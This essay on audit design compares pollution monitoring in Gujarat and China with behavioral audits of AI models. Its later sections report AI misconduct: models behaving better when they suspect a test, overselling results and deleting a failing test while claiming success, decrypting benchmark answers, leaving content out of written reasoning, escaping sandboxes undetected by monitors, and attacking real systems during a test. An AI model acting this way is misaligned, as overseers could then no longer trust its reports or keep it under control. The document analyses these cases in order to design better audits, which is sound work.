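To calculate the bonus, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the result by that pollutant's standard deviation. They averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. A final score of −1 meant the auditor's readings were on average one standard deviation too low. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000. Readings that were too high could cancel out readings that were too low, so the formula penalized bias more than carelessness.

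### How backchecks exposed false reports

A backcheck repeated the audit's pollution measurements in the same places and by the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. One mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. Over hundreds of readings, though, those variations should roughly cancel out. If the auditors' readings are lower on average, either the auditors are understating pollution or the plants are cleaner on audit days.

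Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check plants outside the reform, to measure honesty under the old system. They did not tell the auditors how likely these checks were or pass the results to the regulator.

The legal limit for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors under the old system reported that 93 percent of plants met it, and that 73 percent fell in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The backchecks found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor trying to please a client would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so some auditors had probably written down a number just under the limit without measuring anything.

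A cluster like this one, or the one in China's blue-sky data, can arise without falsification, since a plant may save money by cleaning up just enough to comply. The backchecks in Gujarat ruled out this explanation, because the emissions measured in them did not cluster below the limit.

The table shows the results for all pollutants, calculated from the study's regression estimates. The figures are therefore approximate.

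| | Backchecks within the limit | Audit readings within the limit | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, old system | 55.7% | 84.5% | 28.8 |
| All pollutants, reformed system | 61.5% | 66.9% | 5.4 |
| Water, old system | 53.8% | 81.1% | 27.3 |
| Water, reformed system | 54.6% | 65.3% | 10.7 |
| Air, old system | 58.6% | 89.7% | 31.1 |
| Air, reformed system | 73.1% | 69.7% | −3.4 |

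Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 28.8 percent of all readings as compliant. About 44 percent of readings were actually above the limit, so the auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to 5.4 percent of all readings.

Plants running more cleanly for the auditor can explain little of the 29 percent. Some may have done so, since they knew the audit dates in advance but not the backcheck dates, and even an honest auditor would then have recorded lower pollution than the backcheck did. But plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, and their audit and backcheck readings differed only slightly.

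The reform also changed how the same firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. In a comparison of each firm with itself, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the reformed system.

Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks. Under the old system, auditors had understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the reform removed about 70 percent of this bias. The estimated reduction was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers compared each audit firm only with itself.

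About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, although the law required one. If the dirtiest plants were the ones that filed none, the audits would make the plants as a whole look cleaner than they were, even if every auditor was honest. When the researchers reweighted the data to represent all the plants, the reform's effect on false reports of compliance fell from 23 to 19 percentage points.

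### Why plants reduced their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. They left out plants that were also receiving random extra inspections in their other Gujarat experiment. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28 percent reduction.

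The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained far above the limit. For example, among plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, BOD averaged 191 milligrams per liter, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per liter, would still leave the average plant at roughly five times the limit.

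The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a plant less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases when they found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

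This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The penalty figures come from the regulator's inspections, and before the experiment the regulator had hardly used the audits. Plants may have expected it to take the new reports more seriously, but the study does not show that it punished more plants because of them. The results for individual pollutants are also only loosely consistent with each other. Reports of compliance became more accurate for air than for water, yet the later survey found a clear fall only in water pollution.

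A few extreme readings also account for much of the average reduction. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because the plants concerned had a history of violations and other samples from them were also very dirty. That is a good reason to believe the readings, but the estimate still depends on a handful of plants, and a different sample of plants could easily have given a different figure.

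The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The cost figure includes buying pollution controls but not running them, so the true cost was probably higher.

### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

All the plants in the reformed system received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The researchers had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some of the parts would work alone.

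A simple condition shows why. Let c be the money an auditor saves by not measuring, and L the value of the business and favors that a lenient report brings from the plant. Let q be the chance that someone discovers the false report, and D what the auditor then loses. An auditor who cares only about money reports honestly if

qD > c + L.

Backchecks raise q, the chance that a false report is caught. The bonus and the higher fee raise D, the amount an auditor loses if caught. Random assignment and central payment lower L, the gain from leniency, because the plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. If q is close to zero, a higher fee achieves nothing, because the auditor can keep the money or pass some of it to the plant. Backchecks alone may also fail if leniency still brings in enough clients. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements will be tempted to skip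 them, no matter who assigned the work.

An auditor's chance of facing a backcheck rises with the number of audits. If each audit has an independent 20 percent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has an 89 percent chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

The bonus alone was probably too small to make honest work profitable. An auditor in the least accurate group was paid 17,500 rupees less per audit than one in the most accurate group. The researchers estimate that traveling to the plant, sampling and laboratory tests cost about 26,000 rupees, so skipping them saved more than the bonus was worth. Much of the auditors' honesty probably came from fear of losing future assignments or certification, even though the researchers had not specified any such punishment.

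Some indirect evidence suggests that the bonus helped. In the reformed group, reported pollution was falling over time but jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the second year began and the bonus took effect. There was no jump under the old system. But the researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate they had been in the first year and had drawn new assignments, and either change could have contributed to the jump.

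Duflo and colleagues also found signs that backchecks mattered. Near the end of the experiment, an audit firm whose client had recently been backchecked began to report more accurately on plants under the old system, apparently because it realized that someone might check those plants too.

Gujarat adopted much of the reform across the state in 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditor nor the regulator can choose who audits a plant. According to 3ie's *Improved Gujarat's third-party environmental audit norms*, the new scheme also includes a fee set in advance and backchecks of the auditors' work. The experiment lasted only two years, so it can't show how well this works in the long run. The researchers warn that the people who do the backchecks might eventually collude with auditors.

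### China's centrally chosen monitoring firms

China made a similar change in 2016, when the environment ministry transferred the operation of nearly 1,500 national air stations from local governments to private firms. The ministry divided the cities into 12 lots and gave each of six firms two lots, on contracts from 2016 to 2018.

The ministry chose and paid the firms itself. Each lot contained cities from several provinces, and where a province had two lots, no firm could win both. Officials expected a firm with stations across the country to be less likely to form close ties with any one local government.

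*Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a February 2026 study by Raymond Fisman, Yongxiang Wang and Naide Ye, found that such ties formed anyway. The six firms also sold monitoring equipment and services to local environmental bureaus for additional stations in industrial zones and less urban areas. A city could no longer pay a firm for running its national stations, but it could still give that firm other contracts.

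The researchers examined 431 such contracts from 2015 to 2018. For each city, they compared contracts with the firm that ran its stations to contracts with the other five firms, before and after the reform. In 2015, the chance of a contract between a city and a given firm was 12.5 percent per quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's stations than for the other firms.

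These figures cover only pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one contract during the four years. Across all possible pairs, the increase was 1.2 percentage points from a base of 0.9 percent. The chance of a contract more than doubled by either measure, but only 34 of the 291 cities with comparable economic data ever gave one to their own monitor.

The increase came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough for promotion. It was largest where the secretary was 56 or 57 at the time of the 2018 National People's Congress, and disappeared where the secretary was 58.

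The firms may have won more business because they already had staff in the city and knew the officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* argues that this is less likely because contracts increased abruptly in 2016, whereas familiarity should have grown gradually. Familiarity also can't explain what happened to the pollution readings after the contracts.

### Lower readings and weaker enforcement

After a city first gave a contract to the firm monitoring its air quality, reported PM2.5 fell by about 5 percent, PM10 by 4 percent and the overall air-quality index by 3 percent. Satellite-based PM2.5 within 10 kilometers of the stations did not change. These estimates control for weather, trends in each city, and changes common to a province or a monitoring firm.

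A city might buy monitoring equipment as part of a real cleanup, so they also compared these cities with others that had bought from one of the six firms in the same month, but not from the firm that monitored their air. In that comparison, reported PM2.5 fell by about 8 percent after a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm, while the satellite estimate again stayed flat.

These patterns suggest collusion, but the study has no direct evidence of a deal. It also doesn't show how the readings fell. A firm could have distorted its instruments, or just ignored city workers who sprayed water nearby. Readings fell less in rainy periods, when spraying would have added little, which is weak evidence for spraying.

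Local enforcement also changed. Before the contracts, about 2.9 percent of the industrial firms in the study received an air-pollution penalty in a given quarter. Afterwards, the chance of a penalty fell by about 0.9 percentage points for firms within 15 kilometers of a station and rose by 1.3 points for firms 30 to 45 kilometers away, a difference of 2.2 points. Enforcement against other kinds of pollution did not change in this way.

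Firms near a monitoring station were larger and emitted more on average, so officials seem to have moved their attention away from some of the most important polluters. Automation had previously led cities to punish these firms more often, but cities had less reason to do so if a friendly monitoring firm could keep the readings low.

### How precise are the satellites and the dates?

The conclusion that reported pollution fell without a real improvement depends on the satellite estimates. The main ones come from a NASA dataset that combines satellite readings with a model of the atmosphere. Its original grid cells are about 55 kilometers across. The researchers estimated values on a finer grid, but this can't recover detail that the original data lack. A city could have cleaned the air within 3 kilometers of a station without noticeably changing the cell's average. The estimate also doesn't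 rule out a real fall in pollution of up to about 3 percent.

As a check, the researchers averaged AOD from a 1-kilometer grid within 5 and 10 kilometers of the stations. These averages did not drop after the contracts either. A cleanup of the whole district is therefore unlikely, but the averages could still miss one that covered only a few streets. The decline in penalties near the stations is further evidence against a real cleanup, at least one that relied on punishing factories.

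The timing also raises doubts, because the researchers don't know when private firms took over the stations in each city. The contracts began in January 2016, but the handovers were spread over the following nine months. Some early 2016 readings that the researchers attribute to private firms therefore came from local governments. They argue that this makes the fall in reported pollution look smaller than it was, because cities were already understating pollution before the handover. When they used only data from 2017 and 2018, the fall in reported PM2.5 was slightly larger, at about 7 percent. The fall in PM10 was about the same as before but no longer statistically significant.

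Cities also chose when to sign the contracts. If they were rewarding firms that had already reported low pollution, the readings should have fallen before the contract. If firms were reporting high pollution to pressure cities into buying from them, the readings should have risen first. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* finds neither pattern. Most alternative statistical methods also show a drop when the contract begins, although one gives a smaller and less precise estimate.

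### Did the contracts cancel the reform's benefits?

*Strategic Capture of Monitors* estimates that collusion undid 65 to 130 percent of the outsourcing reform's improvement in air quality, in cities that gave contracts to their own monitors. The calculation covers only cities that were dirtier than the median at the end of 2015. Over the next three years, satellite-based PM2.5 in these dirtier cities fell by 0.56 µg/m3 less if the city had signed such a contract. The researchers divided this by Axbard and Deng's estimate that automatic monitoring had lowered PM2.5 by 0.42 to 0.86 µg/m3:

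0.56 / 0.86 ≈ 65%, and 0.56 / 0.42 ≈ 130%.

The main problem is that Axbard and Deng studied the arrival of automatic monitors in 2015, not the transfer to private firms in 2016. Nobody has separately estimated the improvement that the contracts are supposed to have undone. Axbard and Deng's working paper also gave a similar range for each additional monitor, so dividing by the effect of one monitor would exaggerate the loss in a city that had several.

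The range also leaves out the uncertainty in the 0.56 estimate. With that included, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.0 µg/m3, and the result anywhere from 13 percent to more than 200 percent. In the cleaner half of the cities, the estimate had the opposite sign and was too imprecise to mean much.

A more modest comparison is with the total change in the dirtier cities, where satellite-based PM2.5 fell by an average of 1.9 µg/m3 over the three years. A shortfall of 0.56 µg/m3 is a little under 30 percent of that. This comparison doesn't isolate the reform's effect either, but it gives a better sense of scale. The evidence that contracts were followed by lower readings is much stronger than the evidence that they cancelled the reform's benefits.

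### What central payment leaves open

Both reforms stopped the audited party from choosing the auditor and paying for the audit. This reduced L, the reward for leniency in the earlier condition. But L covers anything of value that the audited party can offer, which in China included other contracts. The firms also worked in the same cities for three years, which gave both sides time to exchange favors.

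Gujarat's reform did not ban other business between auditors and plants, so a similar problem could develop there. It did have a better way to detect false reports, because the engineering colleges took a second measurement at the same spot, whereas researchers in China had to rely on satellites to check the stations. Teams with portable instruments could make surprise visits to a random sample of stations and compare readings, which would settle more quickly whether a firm had tampered with its equipment. They would also need to measure a few hundred meters away to detect water spraying.

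China could also have banned the six firms from taking other contracts in cities they monitored. Fisman, Wang and Ye suggest that fewer firms might then have bid to run the stations, because they would have had to give up local business.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that require auditors to be assigned at random. The rules also bar auditors from having other contracts with the party they audit, or any financial interest in it. How much auditors are paid, and how, was left to later guidelines. If those guidelines allow plants to pay auditors too little, or to pay them directly, some of the old incentives could return.

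### China's 2026 campaign against false testing

Chinese factories still commonly hire private firms to test their emissions. In September 2026, Environment Minister Huang Runqiu said that fraud by monitoring agencies remained a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). The ministry announced a three-stage campaign. Testing firms must first inspect themselves and list the problems they find. The authorities then make sure the firms correct these problems, and finally introduce stricter routine supervision.

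The first stage relies on firms to report their own misconduct, which the worst offenders have the least reason to do. In Norway's randomized experiment, inspectors found more violations than firms disclosed in their own audits. The Chinese ministry plans spot checks for concealed problems and fake corrections, so the results of the first stage will probably depend on how many firms expect a check.

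The environment ministry also issued a notice with China's highest court, its top prosecutors, the police ministry and the market regulator. Xinhua describes 11 measures, including software that looks for abnormal data, rewards for people who report fraud, and random joint inspections of testing firms. Investigators are to pursue related companies as well as the testing firm. This could discourage a factory from asking for a false report, because it would risk punishment along with the testing firm.

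The campaign follows the National People's Congress' *Ecological and Environmental Code of the People's Republic of China* (2026), which took effect on August 15. The Code has 1,242 articles and replaces ten earlier laws, according to a guide from the finance department of Fujian province. Xinhua reports that it prohibits interfering with sampling, fabricating records and similar practices. A monitoring regulation in force since January already banned many of these practices, so enforcement may matter more than the new prohibitions.

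The campaign could raise the chance of catching a dishonest firm and the penalty it faces. But none of the measures Xinhua describes changes who hires or pays the firm that tests a factory's emissions, so a testing firm that refuses to falsify a report can still lose the client to a competitor willing to do it.

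## Which evidence in an AI behavioral audit can the tested model influence?

When auditors test a language model, the model writes much of the evidence: its answers, its reports on finished work, and often the reasoning behind them. The company that trains the model can change all three.

A behavioral audit evaluates a model by what it does and says, in tests or in real use. In a typical test, an auditor writes a scenario, such as a programming task that the model can't finish honestly. The model works through it, often as an agent, meaning it takes many steps on its own and uses tools such as a web browser. A person or a second language model (the judge) reads the transcript and scores it. The auditor repeats this over many scenarios and reports how often the model misbehaved.

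Developers publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The card's assessment covers impossible tasks, honesty, pilot use, attempts to leave a sandbox (a closed computing environment), outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and measurements of the model's internal activity.

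Anthropic relies on such assessments when it decides how dangerous a model is. Its *Risk Report* (2026) uses them as one of four grounds for claiming that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive flaws that the company doesn't know about. The report also lists as a limitation that models may suspect they are being tested (evaluation awareness) more often than Anthropic believes.

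| Evidence | Who produces it | How the model can shape it | How training can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions in tests | The model | It can behave differently if it suspects a test | Can improve conduct everywhere, or only in situations that look like tests |
| Account of its own work | The model | It chooses every word | Can reward reports that sound successful |
| Written reasoning | The model | It can leave things out | Can discourage a statement without changing the conduct behind it |
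| Logs of real use | Software that records what the model does | It may suspect a test here too, and some agents can reach their own logs | Can remove the kinds of misconduct that the developer looks for |
| Internal measurements | Researchers with access to the model's workings | Only indirectly | Can change the internal patterns that the measurement relies on |

### How often do models suspect a test?

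AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. Other developers' models do this too. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost zero to nearly the American level within a few months.

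The rate depends on what researchers count. Anthropic's system card gives 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains how the rate is measured. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a concrete choice. The two figures don't conflict, because a model can consider the possibility of a test in nearly every run and act on it in fewer than half.

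The 43 percent figure does not show whether the affected choices became better or worse. Those choices might include telling the user about a suspected test or dropping a plan to cheat. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's conduct.

Suspicion distorts an audit only if the model suspects a test more often in tests than in real use, and also behaves differently when it does. Let p₁ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and p₂ the share of real sessions in which it does. Let b be its rate of bad conduct when it suspects a test, and c the rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, bad conduct is more common in real use than in tests by

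(p₁ − p₂)(c − b).

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and 16 percent of real sessions. It misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time otherwise. The audit would then find misbehavior in 2.3 percent of runs, while the rate in real use would be 8.7 percent. The audit would be accurate if the model were equally suspicious in real use, or if it behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test. AISI's 96 percent figure is only the first of the four numbers needed for this calculation.

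Internal measurements help because models don't always put their suspicion into words, as Anthropic noted in its system card for Mythos 5. Internal readings suggested that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29 percent of transcripts, according to the summary *Evaluation Awareness*. A model can't edit these readings the way it edits its text. But researchers have to decide which internal pattern means "this is a test", and a pattern that tracks suspicion in the laboratory may not track it elsewhere. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* argues that researchers can't validate their choice without data from real use.

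### Does suspicion change behavior?

Researchers have tried to answer this by changing what a model believes about its situation. In 2025, for example, Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It identified patterns that had grown stronger during alignment training, many of them related to fake or suspicious content, and weakened some. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, as Hobbhahn (2025) of the AI testing organization Apollo Research recounts in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. But weakening these patterns may have had other effects, since a model less alert to suspicious content may also fail to notice that a request is harmful.

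Changing only the instructions avoids this problem. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, using a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

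This is direct evidence that one current model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. But it comes from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The model may also have suspected a test in some runs without the added sentence, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

On the rest of peralice's benchmark, the same model cheated about 10 percent of the time on average, compared with roughly 30 percent for Opus 5.5, and almost never in most environments. But it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Peralice concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5, which suggests that much of the improvement on the benchmark came from recognizing honeypots.

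*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. It compares how agents decide what to do when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during long test tasks with how they make similar decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

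Hsu and Arnesen then ran an experiment in which telling the agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the evaluation's purpose. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning in order to finish the task.

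The sentence that peralice added also stated what the benchmark measured, which helps reconcile the two experiments. Volkswagen's software only had to recognize a test, because running the emission controls was always the way to pass, but a language model also has to infer what the tester wants. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because the tasks in that comparison were similar but not identical.

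A model can also use the belief that nothing is real to excuse bad conduct. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network but left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026).

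To find out why, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that auditors treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

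Newer models have behaved better. AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is low.

XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of tests explains the newer models' improvement. The two often occur together. Claude Sonnet 5's results, for example, fit either explanation, because it did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most of Anthropic's alignment measures but also mentioned tests significantly more often.

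### Checking the model's own account

A model usually ends a task by describing what it did, and the description can be wrong even when the work is easy to check. A reader who relies on the description may overrate the model.

When graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, Peralice nearly mistook this for bugs in the graders, because the model's explanations sounded honest. But the numbers in the explanations differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the code did.

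Training may encourage such reports. If a grader rewards work that looks finished without checking whether it is, the model can earn the reward by sounding successful.

Auditors can score the result of a task instead of relying on the model's account of it. In *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, Kundu (2026) presents ThinkingBox, a Microsoft testing tool that lets an agent work on an isolated set of records and then grades their final state. An agent that claims to have canceled an order would pass only if the database showed the cancellation. This method works best for tasks with a definite outcome and is harder to apply to advice or the choice of a research question.

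A correct result can also be misleading. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the test and decrypted the stored answers. The answers it gave in those cases were correct but didn't measure its ability to search.

### What written reasoning leaves out

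Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and auditors read this text for signs of a bad plan. The text is most informative when the model can't solve the problem without writing. AISI therefore measured how difficult a math problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings. The earlier models AISI tested could solve only problems that would take such a student up to 6 minutes.

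Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI instructs them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't measure how often models do this unasked. OpenAI saw a change closer to spontaneous when its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor was watching. They weren't necessarily hiding anything, but shorter reasoning gives an auditor less to read.

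AISI also tested a monitor that could see models' actions but not their reasoning, by asking the models to try to escape a simulated sandbox. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. But the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI had asked for the escapes and tested a version without the usual safeguards, so the figure measures the model's ability to escape undetected rather than its inclination to do so. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

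The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that some properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening faster than expected. Models' written reasoning still reveals a good deal, however. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. METR, an independent testing organization, found no evidence that a model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

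Hobbhahn warns that developers who try to remove evaluation awareness may only make it less visible. A model trained not to mention tests might still recognize them. Auditors would then lose the model's comments about tests as evidence and have to rely on internal measurements to find out whether it recognizes them.

### Logs and tests built from real use

Logs of real use avoid much of the problem because the work is real and nobody has staged a temptation. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the research organization Transluce examined 8,600 sessions in which agents wrote software for real users. They built a judge to detect two habits, overselling success and weakening review of the work without permission. They counted a case as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences.

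| Source of the sessions | Severe overselling | Severe weakening of review |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own sessions | 0.1% | 0.0% |

In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then wrote that it had converted the tests. The judge could detect this partly because the agent had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, so audits that use logs of real use still depend on what the model writes. The large difference between the two sources could reflect the users, the tasks or the models. Zhang cautions against comparing models because each worked on a different set of sessions.

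Researchers also have to search the right logs. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had entered real computer systems without authorization. The test instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A fourth incident was in transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

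Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a reassuringly low number, although Anthropic relied on its own model to review the flagged transcripts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 nevertheless raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Logs record harm only after it has happened. OpenAI has therefore used them to test unreleased models, as described in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Researchers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, keep the beginning of each conversation and let the new model write the next reply. A judge can then estimate how often the new model would misbehave with ordinary users. Because real people wrote the requests, the model has fewer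 clues that it is being tested.

Outside auditors usually have no access to a company's private conversations. OpenAI tried the method on roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. It covered five of its models and 19 kinds of bad conduct, and compared the results with its estimates from real use. It was concerned that older conversations may not bring out the failures that occur today, because people now use AI differently.

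Replayed conversations are also a poor way to find rare events. If a model did something dangerous once in a million conversations, a sample of 100,000 would have about a 10 percent chance of including a case. Auditors still need invented scenarios for such behavior because they can create the dangerous situation as often as they like, although a model is more likely to recognize an invented scenario as a test.

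## Which lessons from pollution monitoring apply to AI audits?

Pollution readings went wrong in different ways, depending on who could influence them. Most of these failures have a counterpart in AI audits, where the model, its developer or the auditor may influence the result. The table matches each failure with an AI practice and a possible check.

| Pollution signal | Who could alter it | What went wrong | AI counterpart | Possible independent check |
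|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions that a plant reported itself | The plant | Plants hid emissions to save on pollution charges | A model's account of its own work | Inspect the files or records that the model changed |
| City readings that officials sent in by hand | Local officials | Officials lowered readings or left them out | A developer's choice of which test results to publish | Give auditors the transcripts of every run |
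| The count of blue-sky days | Local officials | Readings clustered just below the cutoff | A pass mark on a safety test | Publish all the scores and add tests that the developer hasn't seen |
| Automatic city monitors | Anyone who could change the air nearby | Air improved more near monitors than elsewhere | Training on the behaviors that tests measure | Test related behaviors that the training didn't cover |
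| Monitors that ran on published days | Polluters and local governments | Air was cleaner on sampling days | Tests that the model can recognize | Measure conduct in real use |
| Smokestack monitors | The plant that maintained them | Calibration errors mostly favored the plants | The developer's own monitoring software | Insert known cases of misconduct and count how many the software catches |
| Reports by auditors whom plants paid | The auditor | Auditors hid about two-thirds of violations | Evaluators whom the developer picks and pays | Have a second party repeat a random share of the tests |
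| City monitors that private firms ran | The firm | Readings fell after cities gave the firms other contracts | Evaluators with other business at the developer | Ban such business and compare the results with another evaluator's |

### Trained behaviors, recognizable tests and backchecks

Chinese cities cleaned the air mainly near their monitors, and AI developers can do something similar in training. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. If a model fails a test, the developer can train it on similar scenarios until it passes. The training may make the model more honest in general, or only in situations that resemble the test.

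An auditor could measure how far the improvement extends. Suppose a developer trains a model not to delete failing tests from a computer program. The auditor then finds that similar misconduct has fallen by 80 percent in other programming tasks, 40 percent in spreadsheets and 5 percent in research summaries. Programmers benefit from this training, just as people who live near a monitor benefit from a cleanup. But a developer that reported only the programming result would greatly overstate the improvement for everyone else.

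The lesson from published sampling days applies less directly to AI audits. Random timing can stop a factory from preparing for a measurement, but a model can recognize a test from clues in the task itself, whenever the test is run. An AI audit would instead need scenarios that the model can't tell apart from ordinary work.

Backchecks in Gujarat tested whether auditors reported plants' emissions accurately. In AI audits, a second party could rerun a random sample of an evaluator's tests and score the transcripts again. Suppose an evaluator reports misconduct in 1.7 percent of 1,000 runs, and the second party repeats 200 of them. If the report is accurate, the second party should find about three or four cases. Eight or more would be suspicious, because that many would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time.

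Such a check would expose an evaluator who had dropped bad runs or scored them leniently, but not a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because the second party would see the same good behavior. To detect such a model, the second party needs different evidence, such as tests it designs itself or logs of real use.

### How an accurate audit can mislead

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the cases that it takes for tests and in 8 percent of all others. It suspects a test in 90 percent of audit cases, but in only 10 percent of real ones. The audit then shows a rate of

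0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%,

while the rate in real use is

0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.3%.

Users encounter misconduct more than four times as often as the auditor does, even though the auditor has recorded every case correctly. The next table shows how three changes would affect both rates.

| Change | Rate in the audit | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 7.3% |
| Training halves misconduct only in cases that the model takes for tests | 1.25% | 7.25% |
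| Training halves misconduct only in cases that the model takes for real | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| More realistic tests, so that the model suspects only half of the audit cases | 4.5% | 7.3% |

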